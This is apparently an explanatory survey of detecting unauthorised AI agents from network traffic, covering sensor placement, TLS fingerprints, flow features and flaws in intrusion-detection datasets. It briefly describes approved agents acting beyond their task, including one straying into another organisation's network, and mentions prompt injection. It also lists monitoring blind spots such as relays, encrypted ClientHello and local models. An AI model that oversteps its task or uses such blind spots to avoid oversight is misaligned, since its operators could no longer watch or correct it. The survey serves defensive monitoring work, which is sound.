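# Detecting unauthorised AI programs from network traffic with machine learning

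## What an intrusion detector is, and which AI programs it must find

An intrusion detection system is software that monitors a computer network or a single machine and raises an alarm at signs of an attack or a broken rule. Organisations have used these systems for decades, mostly to detect break-ins and malware. Many now also have to look for programs in which an AI model chooses the next action and other code carries it out. These programs sometimes run on a company's own machines without the company's knowledge. One way to look for them is machine learning, in which a program works out a rule from examples instead of following one a person wrote. The detector learns from past traffic what a network normally carries, or what the traffic of AI programs looks like, and scores new traffic against that pattern.

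The standard definitions come from Scarfone and Mell's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST released a draft revision in 2012 but never finished it and later retired it, so the 2007 text is still the official one. The guide defines incidents to include attacks and any other violation of an organisation's security or acceptable-use rules, and it lists authorised users who misuse their privileges among the causes. Detecting an employee's unapproved AI program can therefore be part of the detector's job, even though the employee has attacked nobody. A system that also cuts the connection or blocks the machine is an intrusion *prevention* system.

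Detectors differ in where they run. A network-based system reads the traffic that passes a given point, typically near the firewall or router where a company's network meets another. A host-based system runs on one machine and can monitor its running programs, the files they open, the system logs, and the machine's own traffic. A network sensor covers every machine whose traffic passes it, including unlisted machines, but it cannot directly show which program on a laptop opened a connection. Host-based software can, but only on machines where it is installed. Scarfone and Mell recommend a combination for most organisations.

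They also describe a network monitor that looks for unusual *flows*. A flow is all the packets that two endpoints exchange in one connection, summarised as a single record of addresses, ports, duration, bytes and packet counts. Much of the machine learning on network traffic uses such records.

### Signatures and anomalies

*Signature detection* compares traffic with patterns written in advance. A signature can be as simple as a file name. Scarfone and Mell's guide gives the example of an email attachment called "freepics.exe", which is a known piece of malware. The method is simple and works very well on known threats, but this signature would miss the same file if the attacker renamed it "freepics2.exe".

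Signature matching carries over fairly easily to AI programs. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) presents an open-source detector for unapproved AI tools on Windows machines. It includes a catalogue of 39 tools and 184 entries for services through which programs reach AI models. A connection to one of those services matches a signature, but a connection to a model at an address that nobody has catalogued does not.

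In *anomaly detection*, the system watches ordinary activity for some days or weeks and builds a description of what is normal, the *baseline*. It then measures how far new activity departs from the baseline and raises an alarm past some threshold, so it can detect attacks that nobody has seen before. For example, web traffic might normally take up 13% of the bandwidth at the company's network border during working hours, and the system would raise an alarm on a day when it took up far more.

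The drawback is false positives, alarms about harmless activity. If a monthly maintenance job moves very large files and the training period falls between two runs, the next run will probably set off an alarm. Baselines also become outdated as networks change. An administrator can let the baseline update itself, but then an attacker who starts small and increases slowly enough can get the attack accepted as normal. Any activity already under way during training, including an attack, becomes part of the baseline, which Scarfone and Mell call a common problem.

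The assumption that baseline traffic contains only approved activity may be a bad one for AI programs in particular. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's figures from nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which about half the developers had installed at least one MCP server, a small program that gives an AI model access to tools or data. If a company with similar usage starts recording a baseline today, and some of those servers are unapproved, the detector will learn to treat their traffic as normal.

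The idea of anomaly detection is about as old as the field. James Anderson suggested in a technical report of 1980 that departures from a user's established habits could give an intruder away, and Dorothy Denning turned the suggestion into a general design in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). Her hypothesis was that anyone who exploits a weakness in a system has to use the system abnormally. Her model drew on a computer's records of what its users did, and kept statistical profiles of their behaviour. One of its tests is simple enough to write out. The system keeps the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of some quantity, and calls a new value x abnormal when

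|x − μ| > dσ

where d is a number that the operator picks. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/d² of values can fall that far out, whatever the shape of the distribution. For d = 4 that is 6.25%. This is a worst case, and real data usually do much better, but it gives a feel for the difficulty: on a network with a million harmless flows a day, 6.25% would be 62,500 false alarms.

### Learning from examples

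Machine learning replaces the hand-picked statistic with a rule that a program derives from data. In *supervised learning*, somebody first labels the data, for example by collecting 100,000 flows and marking each one "AI program" or "other". A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs match the labels as often as possible, and the finished model classifies new flows. It can detect close variants of the programs in its examples, which a signature often can't, but it may well miss a kind of program that resembles none of them.

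In *unsupervised learning* there are no labels. The detector gets normal traffic only, learns its regularities, and gives a high score to whatever fits them badly. One common design, the autoencoder, is a neural network that compresses each flow record and then tries to rebuild it. After training on normal flows it rebuilds those well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the size of the error can serve as the anomaly score. (Somebody still has to vouch that the training traffic was normal, which is a label of a sort, and some writers call the approach semi-supervised for that reason.)

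By 2010 there was a large research literature on detecting intrusions with machine learning, but hardly anyone who ran a real network used it. Machine learning was working well for other tasks, such as spam filtering and product recommendation, and Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) that intrusion detection is a different kind of task. Learning algorithms are good at recognising things similar to their training examples, whereas an anomaly detector has to find things that its training examples don't include.

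They added some more practical difficulties. A poor book recommendation does almost no harm, but every false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a missed attack may do much more harm. Training data are scarce, partly because organisations are reluctant to share their traffic. Normal traffic varies enormously, even within one network. If an alarm shows only that something was unusual, the analyst has to find out what happened and whether it matters. It is also hard to test a detector properly without good public data.

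Fifteen years later, *Network Intrusion Detection* (Feng and Sakurai, 2025) surveyed dozens of neural-network detectors, from a simple network of 2001 to recent ones built on transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. Many of the papers it covers report better results than their predecessors, but Feng and Sakurai find that neural-network detectors still face significant challenges in practical deployment and that signature systems remain among the most widely deployed. Snort, a signature engine from 1998, now runs inside Cisco's commercial firewalls.

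That record is a reason for caution, but it doesn't settle whether machine learning can detect AI programs. Finding a program that communicates with a language model is a narrower task than finding attacks in general. Anyone can run such programs in a laboratory, record their traffic and label it, so the task looks much more like the recognition problems at which machine learning does well. This makes Sommer and Paxson's main objection much weaker for AI programs, though their objections about errors, variability and testing remain as strong as before.

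### Agents, harnesses and model calls

A language model takes in text and produces text. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out that, by itself, it can't edit a file, run a test or remember an earlier session. Those abilities come from the software around it, called the *harness*. Claude Code and OpenAI Codex are well-known examples. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that the word has no agreed definition. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) proposes four conditions: a loop that alternates reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; a way to decide what text enters the model's limited window; and controls, such as limits and checks. A model and a harness together make an *AI agent*, a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions that tools then carry out.

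Suppose an employee tells a coding agent to repair a failing test. The harness sends the model the instruction and a list of available tools. The model's reply contains a command that runs the test. The harness executes the command and sends the output back to the model, along with the earlier messages. The next three replies contain commands to read a file, change it and run the test again, one command per reply. This continues until the model replies that the work is finished or the harness reaches a limit. Each request to the model, with its reply, is one *model call*. The whole run, from instruction to final answer, is an *episode*.

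If the model runs in a provider's data centre, every model call crosses the network. An episode then appears to a monitor as a series of exchanges with one service, separated by gaps while the tools run. Some tools also open their own connections.

Not every program that calls a model is an agent. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats a single model call as a degenerate case, an agent that gives one answer and takes no outside action. A mail program that uses a model to summarise messages is an example. Canale and Soulis count a program as an agent when it calls a model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings. Their definition covers both a commercial coding assistant and a homemade script of a few dozen lines.

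### The programs a monitor may have to find

The most familiar case is an agent that an employee runs without approval. Canale and Soulis say that this employee typically means well, wants to get more done, often doesn't know that a policy exists, and doesn't try to hide. The surveys they cite suggest that there are many such employees. In a 2024 study by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 78% of those who used AI at work brought their own tools, and in a 2025 survey of 48,000 people, 44% of employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules. These figures cover all AI tools, including chatbots, so they are better evidence that employees are willing to use AI without approval than of how many agents they run. Home-made agents are harder to find because they have no installer or product name.

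An approved agent can also act outside its task. The company knows the program and expects its calls to the model, so the problem is its other actions. An agent works with its user's rights, so one assigned to repair a test may also install packages, schedule a script or contact a server unrelated to the test. Sometimes an outsider causes this by planting instructions in a document or web page that the agent reads, an attack called prompt injection.

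An outside attacker may use a model to choose the steps of an attack. Feng and Sakurai review work in which language models help with penetration testing (authorised trial attacks) and generate traffic meant to evade detectors. The model calls usually take place at the attacker's end, so the defender sees only what arrives, such as scans, login attempts and exploits. An ordinary intrusion detector should already raise an alarm at these, and the added task is to determine whether a model is behind them. The categories can overlap. When an approved agent strays from its owner's network into another organisation's, as happened in 2026, that organisation faces an outside attacker.

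Some malware sends requests from an infected machine inside the company out to a model, which writes the next commands. These requests are a possible trace, especially if the machine has no reason to call a model. Malware that was only written with a model's help doesn't have to call one, and its traffic may look like that of any other malware.

The last case is an unapproved training or inference job, in which someone uses company machines to build or run a model. The job may not contact an AI provider. Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio serve a model from a port on the local machine, and when the agent using the model runs on the same machine, their exchanges never reach the network. However, a training job spread across several machines moves a lot of data between them, and either kind of job may begin with a very large download.

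All of these resemble harmless programs. The command `npm install`, which JavaScript programmers use to fetch libraries, downloads packages over encrypted connections and runs their installation scripts, much as a coding agent does. An administrator's script that calls a Microsoft web service and then runs commands also behaves much like a coding agent. A nightly backup can move as much data as a theft or a training run. Software updaters contact an outside server at regular intervals, as much malware does to communicate with its operator. A search engine's crawler requests page after page at machine speed, as an attacker's agent might when it maps a website. Canale and Soulis argue that every agent has a *behavioural twin*, an ordinary program that behaves exactly as the agent does but talks to a service that is not an AI model.

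Approved agents are the programs most similar to unapproved ones, since both may be the same product with the same model behind it. Detection therefore involves two questions, whether traffic comes from an AI program and whether that program is authorised. A detector can get better at answering the first with better sensors, more examples and better models. The second also requires a policy specifying which programs are approved, for whom, on which machines and for what tasks. For example, two employees can run the same coding agent on identical laptops and produce indistinguishable flows, even if only one of them has permission.

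How much each question matters depends on the case. For malware, the second question hardly arises. For an approved agent that has strayed from its task, the first is already settled, and the second depends on whether anyone recorded what the agent was supposed to do. Neither question can be answered from an anomaly score alone, because traffic from a new backup schedule is unusual, while traffic from an unapproved agent that half the developers have been running for a year is not.

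## Choosing where to watch the network and what to record

When a coding agent on an employee's laptop calls a model, the laptop first looks up the provider's network address using a DNS resolver, a server that translates names into addresses. It then opens an encrypted connection, which leaves the company through its internet gateway and ends at the provider's servers. A sensor at any of these points records part of the exchange. Its position limits which AI programs a detector can find, because training can't make up for traffic that never reaches the sensor.

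### Where a sensor can sit

| Place | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Internet gateway | Model calls from unapproved agents and from malware; an approved agent's contact with unexpected outside servers; an outside attacker's scans and login attempts; large model downloads | Which program opened a connection; models that run inside the company; traffic between internal machines; laptops away from the office |
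| Links between internal machines | An agent or intruder that tries other internal machines; a training job spread over several machines; calls to a model on another internal machine | Anything that stays on one machine; calls to outside services that take another route |
| DNS resolver | The names of model services and other servers that agents and malware look up | What happened after the lookup; connections to a bare address; programs that use a different resolver; most of an outside attack |
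| Endpoint (the laptop or server itself) | The program and user behind a model call; the commands that the program starts; models on local ports; all of this away from the office too | Machines without the software; agents inside virtual machines; agents that run in a provider's cloud |
| Server being visited | The visits of an outside attacker's agent, or of another organisation's agent that has strayed | The visitor's model calls and whatever it does elsewhere |

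The usual place to start is the gateway, where one sensor covers every machine in the office. The sensor has to sit on the office side of any router that rewrites addresses, because past the router all the laptops may appear under a single address. Commercial gateway products rely on signatures, and Canale and Soulis report that Microsoft's catalogue lists more than 31,000 applications.

Endpoint software can identify the program, but how often it checks matters. Canale and Soulis's detector takes a snapshot once an hour, and in their tests about one scan in three caught an agent that worked intermittently. The alternative is continuous logging with a tool such as Microsoft's Sysmon, which can record every new process, connection and DNS lookup, along with the process responsible. A rule could then flag any process that looks up a model provider's domain and afterwards starts a command shell.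 Canale and Soulis expect such a rule to catch agents that run for only a few seconds, but they didn't test it. Continuous logging also requires collecting and storing far more data.

Network and endpoint records are more useful together. *Accurate TLS Fingerprinting using Destination Context and Knowledge Bases* (Anderson and McGrew, 2020) describes a system at Cisco that joins the two for more than 50 million connections a day. Software on each machine records which program opened a connection, and a network sensor records the details visible in the traffic. Both records contain the connection's *five-tuple* (two addresses, two ports and the protocol) and start time, so the system can match them. It discards pairs whose start times differ by more than five seconds, which removes less than 0.1% of the data.

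A sensor on a company's own web server can record an outside agent's activity only on that site, but in great detail. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) logged request times, connection details, clicks, scrolling and mouse movements on a test site. One of their pages shows a button only while the mouse hovers over a panel. A person has to find the button with the mouse, whereas an agent that reads the page's underlying code may go straight to it.

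A visitor's IP address is of limited use for identifying AI agents. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) sent AI web agents to their own test sites. The cloud version of one agent, BrowserUse, arrived from 35 networks, and only 2% of its addresses looked like a data centre's, because the service routes its agents through home internet connections.

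### What encryption hides and what it leaves visible

Almost all of this traffic uses Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption behind secure websites. TLS hides the instruction to the model, the reply, any commands in the reply, and which page a program requests from a website. It doesn't hide the addresses and ports at the two ends, or the size, direction and time of each packet. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues, 2026) gives encryption, privacy rules and the volume of traffic as the reasons detectors increasingly depend on these features. A company can decrypt traffic at its gateway if it installs its own certificate on every machine, but it can then also read its employees' prompts.

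The opening message of a TLS connection, the ClientHello, is usually readable because the client sends it before the two sides have agreed on a key. It lists the TLS versions and encryption methods the client supports, along with optional features called extensions. One extension normally contains the name of the server the client wants to reach. The DNS lookup that comes before the connection is often unencrypted too.

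Network monitoring may show that a certain laptop contacted a certain model provider at 10:02, sent 40 kilobytes and received 12 kilobytes over nine seconds, but not whether the model was fixing a test or planning a theft.

### TLS fingerprints

The lists in a ClientHello depend on the software that wrote it, so they can serve as a fingerprint. An older method, JA3, uses five fields, which VMware lists as the TLS version, the accepted cipher suites (combinations of encryption methods), the extensions, the elliptic curves and the curve formats. JA3 joins their numeric codes into a string and hashes it into a short fingerprint. Two clients that send the same values in the same order get the same fingerprint.

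In 2023 Google changed Chrome so that it shuffles its extensions, and one browser then produced a great many JA3 codes. The newer JA4 method avoids this by sorting the lists first. The documentation for Apache Traffic Server's *JA4 Fingerprint Plugin* gives an example:

`t13d1516h2_8daaf6152771_b186095e22b6`

The first part is human-readable and shows that the client used the ordinary transport protocol TCP (t) and TLS 1.3 (13), named a domain (d), offered 15 cipher suites and 16 extensions, and asked to use the web protocol HTTP/2 (h2). The second part is a hash of the sorted cipher suites, and the third is a hash of the sorted extensions. APNIC's *JA4+ network fingerprinting* (2023) notes that many household devices also use HTTP/2, so "h2" doesn't prove that the client is a browser.

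A fingerprint identifies the code that builds the ClientHello, and most programs take that code from a library or a browser. Anderson and McGrew examined the 100 most common fingerprints in their data for May 2020 and found a median of 24.5 program names per fingerprint. They also checked a public list of JA3 codes used by malware. Of the 68 codes they could decode, 59 were more typical of harmless programs such as Internet Explorer, Python and Java, and 12 led to a million or more false positives in ten days at one site.

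Agents share fingerprints in the same way. On a local machine, Fayolle and colleagues found the same JA4 codes for a person using Chrome, for scripted browsers without AI, and for the agents OpenClaw, BrowserUse and Claude's browser extension. All of them run on the same browser engine. When OpenClaw fetched pages through a Python library instead, it shared a code with cURL, a standard download tool. But ChatGPT's agent, which runs in the cloud, had its own code.

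One program can also have several fingerprints. Chrome produces one for a new connection, another for a resumed connection, and others over QUIC, a newer transport protocol. APNIC says that QUIC could make up half the traffic of an organisation that relies heavily on Google's products, so a sensor that reads only TCP could miss much of that organisation's traffic.

Anderson and McGrew's remedy is to combine the fingerprint with the destination. For each program z that has used the fingerprint before, their system computes

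score(z) = log P(z) + Σ wᵢ log P(fᵢ | z)

and picks the program with the highest score. P(z) is the program's share of past connections with this fingerprint, the fᵢ are features of the destination, and P(fᵢ | z) is how often the program's past connections had that feature. The weights wᵢ come from the data: about 0.97 for the server name, 0.53 for the address and 0.004 for the port.

Suppose that 99% of past connections with a certain Python fingerprint came from a backup script and 1% from a home-made agent. A new connection with that fingerprint contains a model provider's server name, which appeared in 90% of the agent's past connections and 0.1% of the script's. If the system goes by the server name alone, the agent scores ln 0.01 + 0.97 × ln 0.9 = −4.71 and the script scores ln 0.99 + 0.97 × ln 0.001 = −6.71. The agent's score is higher, so the system picks it even though it is far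 rarer.

### An agent episode on the wire

In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded the traffic of several thousand agent episodes along with the agents' own logs, so they could match packets to actions. In one episode, the agent had to answer a question, so it searched the web, fetched a page, searched again and wrote its answer.

An episode like this starts with a model call. The laptop looks up the provider's address, opens a connection and uploads the instruction and the list of tools in a burst of large packets. After a pause while the model works, the reply comes back as a long run of small packets, because the model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. According to *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025), most services send each token as soon as it is produced so that the user waits less.

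These small packets can be regular. *NetEcho* (2025) examined replies from the programming interface of DeepSeek, a Chinese model provider. The packets came at stable intervals, and their lengths were close to multiples of one basic size. A packet of 804 bytes, for example, is about three times 266, which suggests that it held three tokens. A token is only a few letters long, so nearly all of the 266 bytes must be data wrapped around it. DeepSeek's packets mostly held between one and three tokens, while 98% of the packets from OpenAI's GPT interface held two. Packet timing also differed between DeepSeek's chatbot and its programming interface, so a detector trained on one may not recognise the other.

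The traffic that follows the model's reply depends on which tool the reply tells the agent to use. If the agent runs a test on the laptop, there may be little or no traffic until the test ends. A web fetch causes a DNS lookup for the site, a new connection and a download. A web search may not contact a search engine at all, because the coding agent Claude Code sends its searches to the model's provider. Li and colleagues saw mostly traffic with the provider during searches.

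After an AI program downloads a web page, it includes the page's text in its next model call, so an upload to the model provider often comes soon after a download from a website. Uploads also tend to grow during an episode because each call resends the earlier messages. A download followed by an upload is a useful clue, but a script that fetches news articles and sends them to a translation service produces the same pattern.

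Li and colleagues' totals work out to about 89 flows and 33 megabytes per episode, but the averages differ widely by type of work. Coding and data analysis averaged 40 flows and 65 megabytes, while operating web applications averaged 219 flows and 47 megabytes. A detector trained only on coding episodes would be poor at recognising agents that operate web applications.

Agents running the same model can produce different traffic. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) ran teams of two to five agents on ten categories of task, all with the same small model. It attributes their distinct packet patterns to the number of coordination rounds, the size of requests and replies, and the amount of tool activity between calls. In some teams every agent contacted every other, and in others a central planner passed on all the messages. If such a team is spread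 over several machines, a sensor on the internal links could record that structure.

### From packets to a flow record

Most detectors don't take raw packets as input. They take *features*, numbers that a program computes from the packets. Here is an invented model call from a laptop at 10.0.0.5, port 51544, to a provider at 203.0.113.9, port 443, leaving out the opening handshake and the acknowledgements:

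| Time (seconds) | Direction | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | out | 1,400 |
| 0.01 | out | 1,400 |
| 0.02 | out | 600 |
| 1.20 | in | 270 |
| 1.25 | in | 270 |
| 1.30 | in | 540 |
| 1.35 | in | 270 |
| 1.40 | in | 810 |
| 1.45 | in | 270 |

The flow record keeps the five-tuple and replaces the nine rows with totals and averages:

| Feature | Value |
|---|---|
| Duration | 1.45 s |
| Packets out / in | 3 / 6 |
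| Bytes out / in | 3,400 / 2,430 |
| Mean packet size, all / out / in | 648 / 1,133 / 405 bytes |
| Gap between packets, mean / median / longest | 0.18 / 0.05 / 1.18 s |

The mean gap of 0.18 seconds describes this connection poorly, because the connection has one long gap while the model works and then a packet every 0.05 seconds. A file transfer with a packet every 0.18 seconds would have the same mean. The median and the longest gap distinguish the two, so it is useful to record several statistics for each quantity. But even these would stay the same if the long gap came at the end of the connection instead of before the reply, because the flow record doesn't preserve the order of events.

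### Packets, flows or sessions

Full packet capture keeps everything the sensor picks up, but it takes up a lot of space. Li and colleagues' 3,114 episodes fill 104 gigabytes as packets. Their 276,417 flows would take 55 megabytes as flow records, assuming 200 bytes per record, or about 1/1,900 of the space. If a company's developers ran 20,000 such episodes a day, the agents alone would generate about 670 gigabytes of packets daily, or 355 megabytes of flow records.

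A detector that can't decrypt packet contents has little use for them, so a sensor can save most of the storage space by recording only each packet's time, direction and size. The sensor still has to process every packet as it passes, but ordinary computers can do this at high speed with the right software. For example, Anderson and McGrew's open-source tool, mercury, works on links of 30 gigabits per second and more.

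Flow records take few resources to collect, and many routers already produce them in standard formats such as NetFlow and IPFIX. However, they don't preserve the order of packets or show how one flow relates to the next. In the question-answering episode, the web fetch has its own record, while several model calls may share one if the harness keeps its connection to the provider open. Neither record looks much like an agent by itself. El Mahdaouy and colleagues criticise detectors that judge every flow separately, because the evidence of an attack is often spread over many flows and several machines, and over minutes or days.

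A *session record* is meant to solve this by grouping the flows from one piece of work, ideally one episode. It needs little more storage than the flows do, but it takes more memory and computation, because the system has to keep track of each machine's recent flows and decide which ones belong together. Li and colleagues could do this easily because they ran every task in its own isolated network environment and had the agent's log to mark where each action began. On a real laptop, a browser, a mail program and a software updater communicate at the same time, and a network sensor may put their flows into the agent's session. A session record that keeps only totals also loses the order of events.

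A sensible compromise is probably to keep flow records for all connections, and packet times and sizes only for connections to model services or unrecognised destinations. A detector can then build sessions from the flows and examine packet timing in the connections that matter most.

### Blind spots

A network sensor can't detect a model running on the same laptop as the agent, but endpoint software can find it if the model listens on a known port or loads a known library. If the model runs on another machine in the building, a sensor between the two machines can record the exchange. An agent that runs entirely in a provider's cloud is harder to detect because the company's sensors may record only an employee's browser contacting the provider, while the agent's own visits show up on other people's servers.

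Shared infrastructure hides the provider even when the calls do cross the network. Many services sit behind a content-delivery network, a company whose servers handle traffic for many unrelated sites from the same addresses. Fayolle and colleagues cite a figure of 22.7% of all websites for Cloudflare alone in May 2026. An address in such a network therefore reveals very little about which service a program contacted. Endpoint software can check the laptop's own list of recent DNS lookups, but Canale and Soulis found that Windows kept a provider's name for only one to five minutes, and a connection can stay open for much longer. Providers with their own addresses are easier to identify. Anthropic, for example, publishes the address ranges it reserves for its programming interface, so a sensor can recognise a connection to them at any time.

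Relays cause a similar problem. Services such as OpenRouter resell hundreds of models through one interface, so a monitor can tell that a program calls a model but not whose model it is. A private relay with an unremarkable name can hide that a model is involved at all. Canale and Soulis note that most agents can switch to a relay through a single configuration setting.

The server name is also becoming less dependable. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026) sets out an internet standard under which the client encrypts its real ClientHello with the server's public key. An outer ClientHello remains readable, but it may name only the content-delivery network. The addresses, packet sizes and timing stay visible, and so does the DNS lookup unless the client encrypts that as well. Rescorla and colleagues caution, in a passage Canale and Soulis quote, that the method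 doesn't by itself protect a server's identity if the lookup or the address reveals it.

Not much changes if the provider has its own addresses. But if the provider is behind a shared network and the client encrypts its lookups, the monitor loses the feature that Anderson and McGrew's system weights most heavily. In the Python fingerprint example, if the address fitted both programs equally well, the backup script would now score higher and the detector would miss the agent.

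## Training a detector on recorded traffic

Training a supervised detector on recorded traffic takes six steps. For a detector of AI agents, they would be:

1. **Collect.** Record traffic with agents in it and traffic without, preferably on the network where the detector will run.
2. **Label.** Mark each flow "AI program" or "other", using evidence from outside the traffic, such as the agents' own logs.
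3. **Clean.** Remove broken records, exact duplicates and any field that gives the answer away.
4. **Split.** Set part of the data aside for the final test, and a smaller part for choosing the alarm threshold.
5. **Train.** Fit the model to the rest.
6. **Check.** Score it on the test part, class by class, and find out which features it relies on.

The fifth step is now fairly easy. For example, Silva, Pinto and colleagues (2025), in *Binary and Multiclass Cyberattack Classification on GeNIS Dataset*, trained five kinds of model on an ordinary laptop. Mistakes in the other steps can go unnoticed for years. The best-documented example is in CIC-IDS2017, a public recording of attacks that researchers have used to train and compare many detectors.

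### The errors in CIC-IDS2017

The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity made the recording over five days in July 2017. It built a small company network and a separate network to attack it from. According to *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024), software imitated 25 users in the company. The recording takes up more than 40 gigabytes and contains 14 types of attack. A program called CICFlowMeter turned the packets into about 2.8 million flow records with around 80 features each.

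Nobody could label that many flows by hand, so the institute used a rule. The institute knew the addresses of the attackers and victims and the hours of each attack, and it labelled every flow from an attacker to a victim during those hours with the name of the attack.

For *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (2021), Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen read CICFlowMeter's source code and went through the recording by hand. They found that the program ended a TCP flow at the first closing packet, although a connection ends only after both sides have sent one. The leftover packets, usually two, then became a new flow with the same label. These extra flows made up 25.9% of the dataset. Some of them also caused CICFlowMeter to swap the sender and receiver of the next flow. Because the labelling rule depended on direction, it could then mark an attack as harmless.

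The rule also labelled flows regardless of what happened inside them. In the botnet attack, the controller refused two out of three connection attempts from the infected machines, and the rule labelled the refused connections as botnet traffic too. One of the denial-of-service tools was an outdated version that told the server to close each connection, although the attack works only if connections stay open.

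Engelen and colleagues repaired CICFlowMeter, rebuilt the flows from the original packets and gave a separate label, "attempted", to attack connections in which the attacker sent no data. They then trained a random forest, a classifier in which many decision trees vote, on the old and new versions of the dataset. The table gives its F1 scores, which combine recall with precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and reach 1 only if both are perfect.

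| Class | Flows, original | Flows, corrected | F1, original | F1, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Password guessing on a website | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| Port scan | 158,842 | 159,023 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Overall accuracy was 0.99 both times because the harmless flows and the big attack classes far outnumber everything else, so that figure alone would not have revealed the problem. On the original data, the forest had learned to recognise botnet traffic by the reset packets of refused connections, which means it was detecting failed connections. Better learning only partly explains the higher scores. This experiment also counted the "attempted" flows as harmless, which removed many confusing cases from the attack classes and made the test easier.

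*Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (Pekar and Jozsa, 2024) compares five versions of the dataset and reports further errors. About 64,000 port-scan flows from the Thursday were not labelled as port scans in either the original or Engelen and colleagues' correction. The original records for the Monday alone contained almost 300,000 negative values, some in fields such as duration, which cannot be negative. Yet a random forest scored highly on all five versions, and Pekar and Jozsa warn that high scores can hide flaws in the data.

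Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) found that researchers test on different subsets of the dataset's classes. Readers who see a score on "CIC-IDS2017" should first check which version and which classes it covers.

### Cleaning and class imbalance

Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) extended the audit to the dataset's 2018 successor in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* and released corrected versions of both datasets. Zaro (2026) cleaned the corrected 2017 release further in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*. Dropping incomplete records left 2,099,971 flows, and he then removed another 384,774, nearly all of them exact duplicates. Port scans shrank the most in proportion, from the 159,023 that Engelen and colleagues had counted to 7,695 distinct ones, presumably because probes of closed ports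 look very similar.

| Class | Distinct flows | Share | Balancing weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 1,432,904 | 83.5% | 0.13 |
| Denial of service (DoS) | 171,634 | 10.0% | 1.1 |
| Distributed denial of service (DDoS) | 95,144 | 5.5% | 2.0 |
| Port scan | 7,695 | 0.45% | 25 |
| Password guessing (FTP, SSH) | 6,933 | 0.40% | 27 |
| Botnet | 736 | 0.04% | 259 |
| Web attacks | 104 | 0.006% | 1,832 |
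| Infiltration | 36 | 0.002% | 5,294 |
| Heartbleed | 11 | 0.0006% | 17,325 |

A detector that labelled every flow harmless would be right 83.5% of the time. Missing every infiltration and Heartbleed flow would lower a detector's accuracy by less than 0.003%. Training that only minimises the number of mistakes therefore gives almost no weight to the rare classes.

The usual remedy is to make mistakes on rare classes more expensive. Parkar, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *ST-GAT*, give each class c the weight

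w = N / (C × N_c)

where N is the number of flows, C the number of classes and N_c the number of flows in class c. For Heartbleed that is 1,715,197 / (9 × 11), or about 17,325, as in the last column of the table. A mistake on one Heartbleed flow then costs as much as mistakes on 130,000 harmless ones. But weighting can't add information. Eleven flows still show very little of what the attack can look like, and if one of the eleven has the wrong label, that error counts 130,000 times over as well.

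Another option is to change how many flows of each class are in the training data. Zaro trained on 80,000 of the harmless flows and at most 15,000 of each attack type, and left out the infiltration and Heartbleed attacks. Some researchers instead create extra flows for a rare class by interpolating between two real ones. If the class is small and noisy, the created flows may be near copies of real ones or may resemble flows of another class.

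Parkar and colleagues compared three remedies for class imbalance on a graph-based neural network, using the 2018 dataset. The average F1 across classes was 96.65% with weighting, 95.43% with a method that learns from a few examples per class, and 94.37% with balanced resampling. I wouldn't conclude much from a gap of two points, because the two rarest classes had only 3 and 9 test cases and each class counts equally in the average.

 

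Lab recordings can also have the opposite imbalance, with far more malicious traffic than normal traffic. In GeNIS, the 2025 dataset that Silva and colleagues used, 92.6% of the flows are malicious. A recording made to train an agent detector could easily consist mostly of agent traffic, although agents may account for a tiny part of a real company's flows. In *Network Intrusion Datasets*, Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025) recommend training on roughly balanced classes and testing on realistic proportions.

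### Splitting without leakage

Leakage means that information about the test answers gets into the training, which makes the score too high. It happens most easily when a program splits flows at random between the training and test sets. Flows from one attack session are nearly identical, so the detector is tested on close copies of flows it was trained on.

Zaro compared random splits with splits by time. With a random split and a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, all four of his detectors caught at least 99.9% of known attacks. He then trained three of them on the earliest 70% of each class and tested them on the latest 30%. The random forest caught 99.5% of attacks, boosted trees (a related method) 99.8%, and a convolutional neural network 96.2%. The false positive rate rose to between 1.4% and 1.6%. These drops in detection are fairly small, but the test may understate the effect,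 because the later traffic came from the same five days and network, and a session could still have traffic in both the training and test data.

The episode is the natural unit for splitting agent traffic into training and test sets. A random split of flows would put some from almost every episode in both sets. A researcher can measure how much this inflates a score by repeating the test with whole episodes, machines or days held back from training and comparing the results. Searching for identical records in both sets is a quick first check.

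Test data can also leak into training when a detector judges a series of flows. Parkar and colleagues feed their model windows of 20 flows. If each window started 10 flows after the last one, neighbouring windows would share half their flows, and some shared flows could end up in both the training and test sets. They avoid this by starting each window where the previous one ends. They also compute the averages for rescaling features from the training set alone, because averages over the whole dataset carry information about the test flows. Anyone who creates synthetic flows by interpolating before the split may likewise train the detector on blends of test flows.

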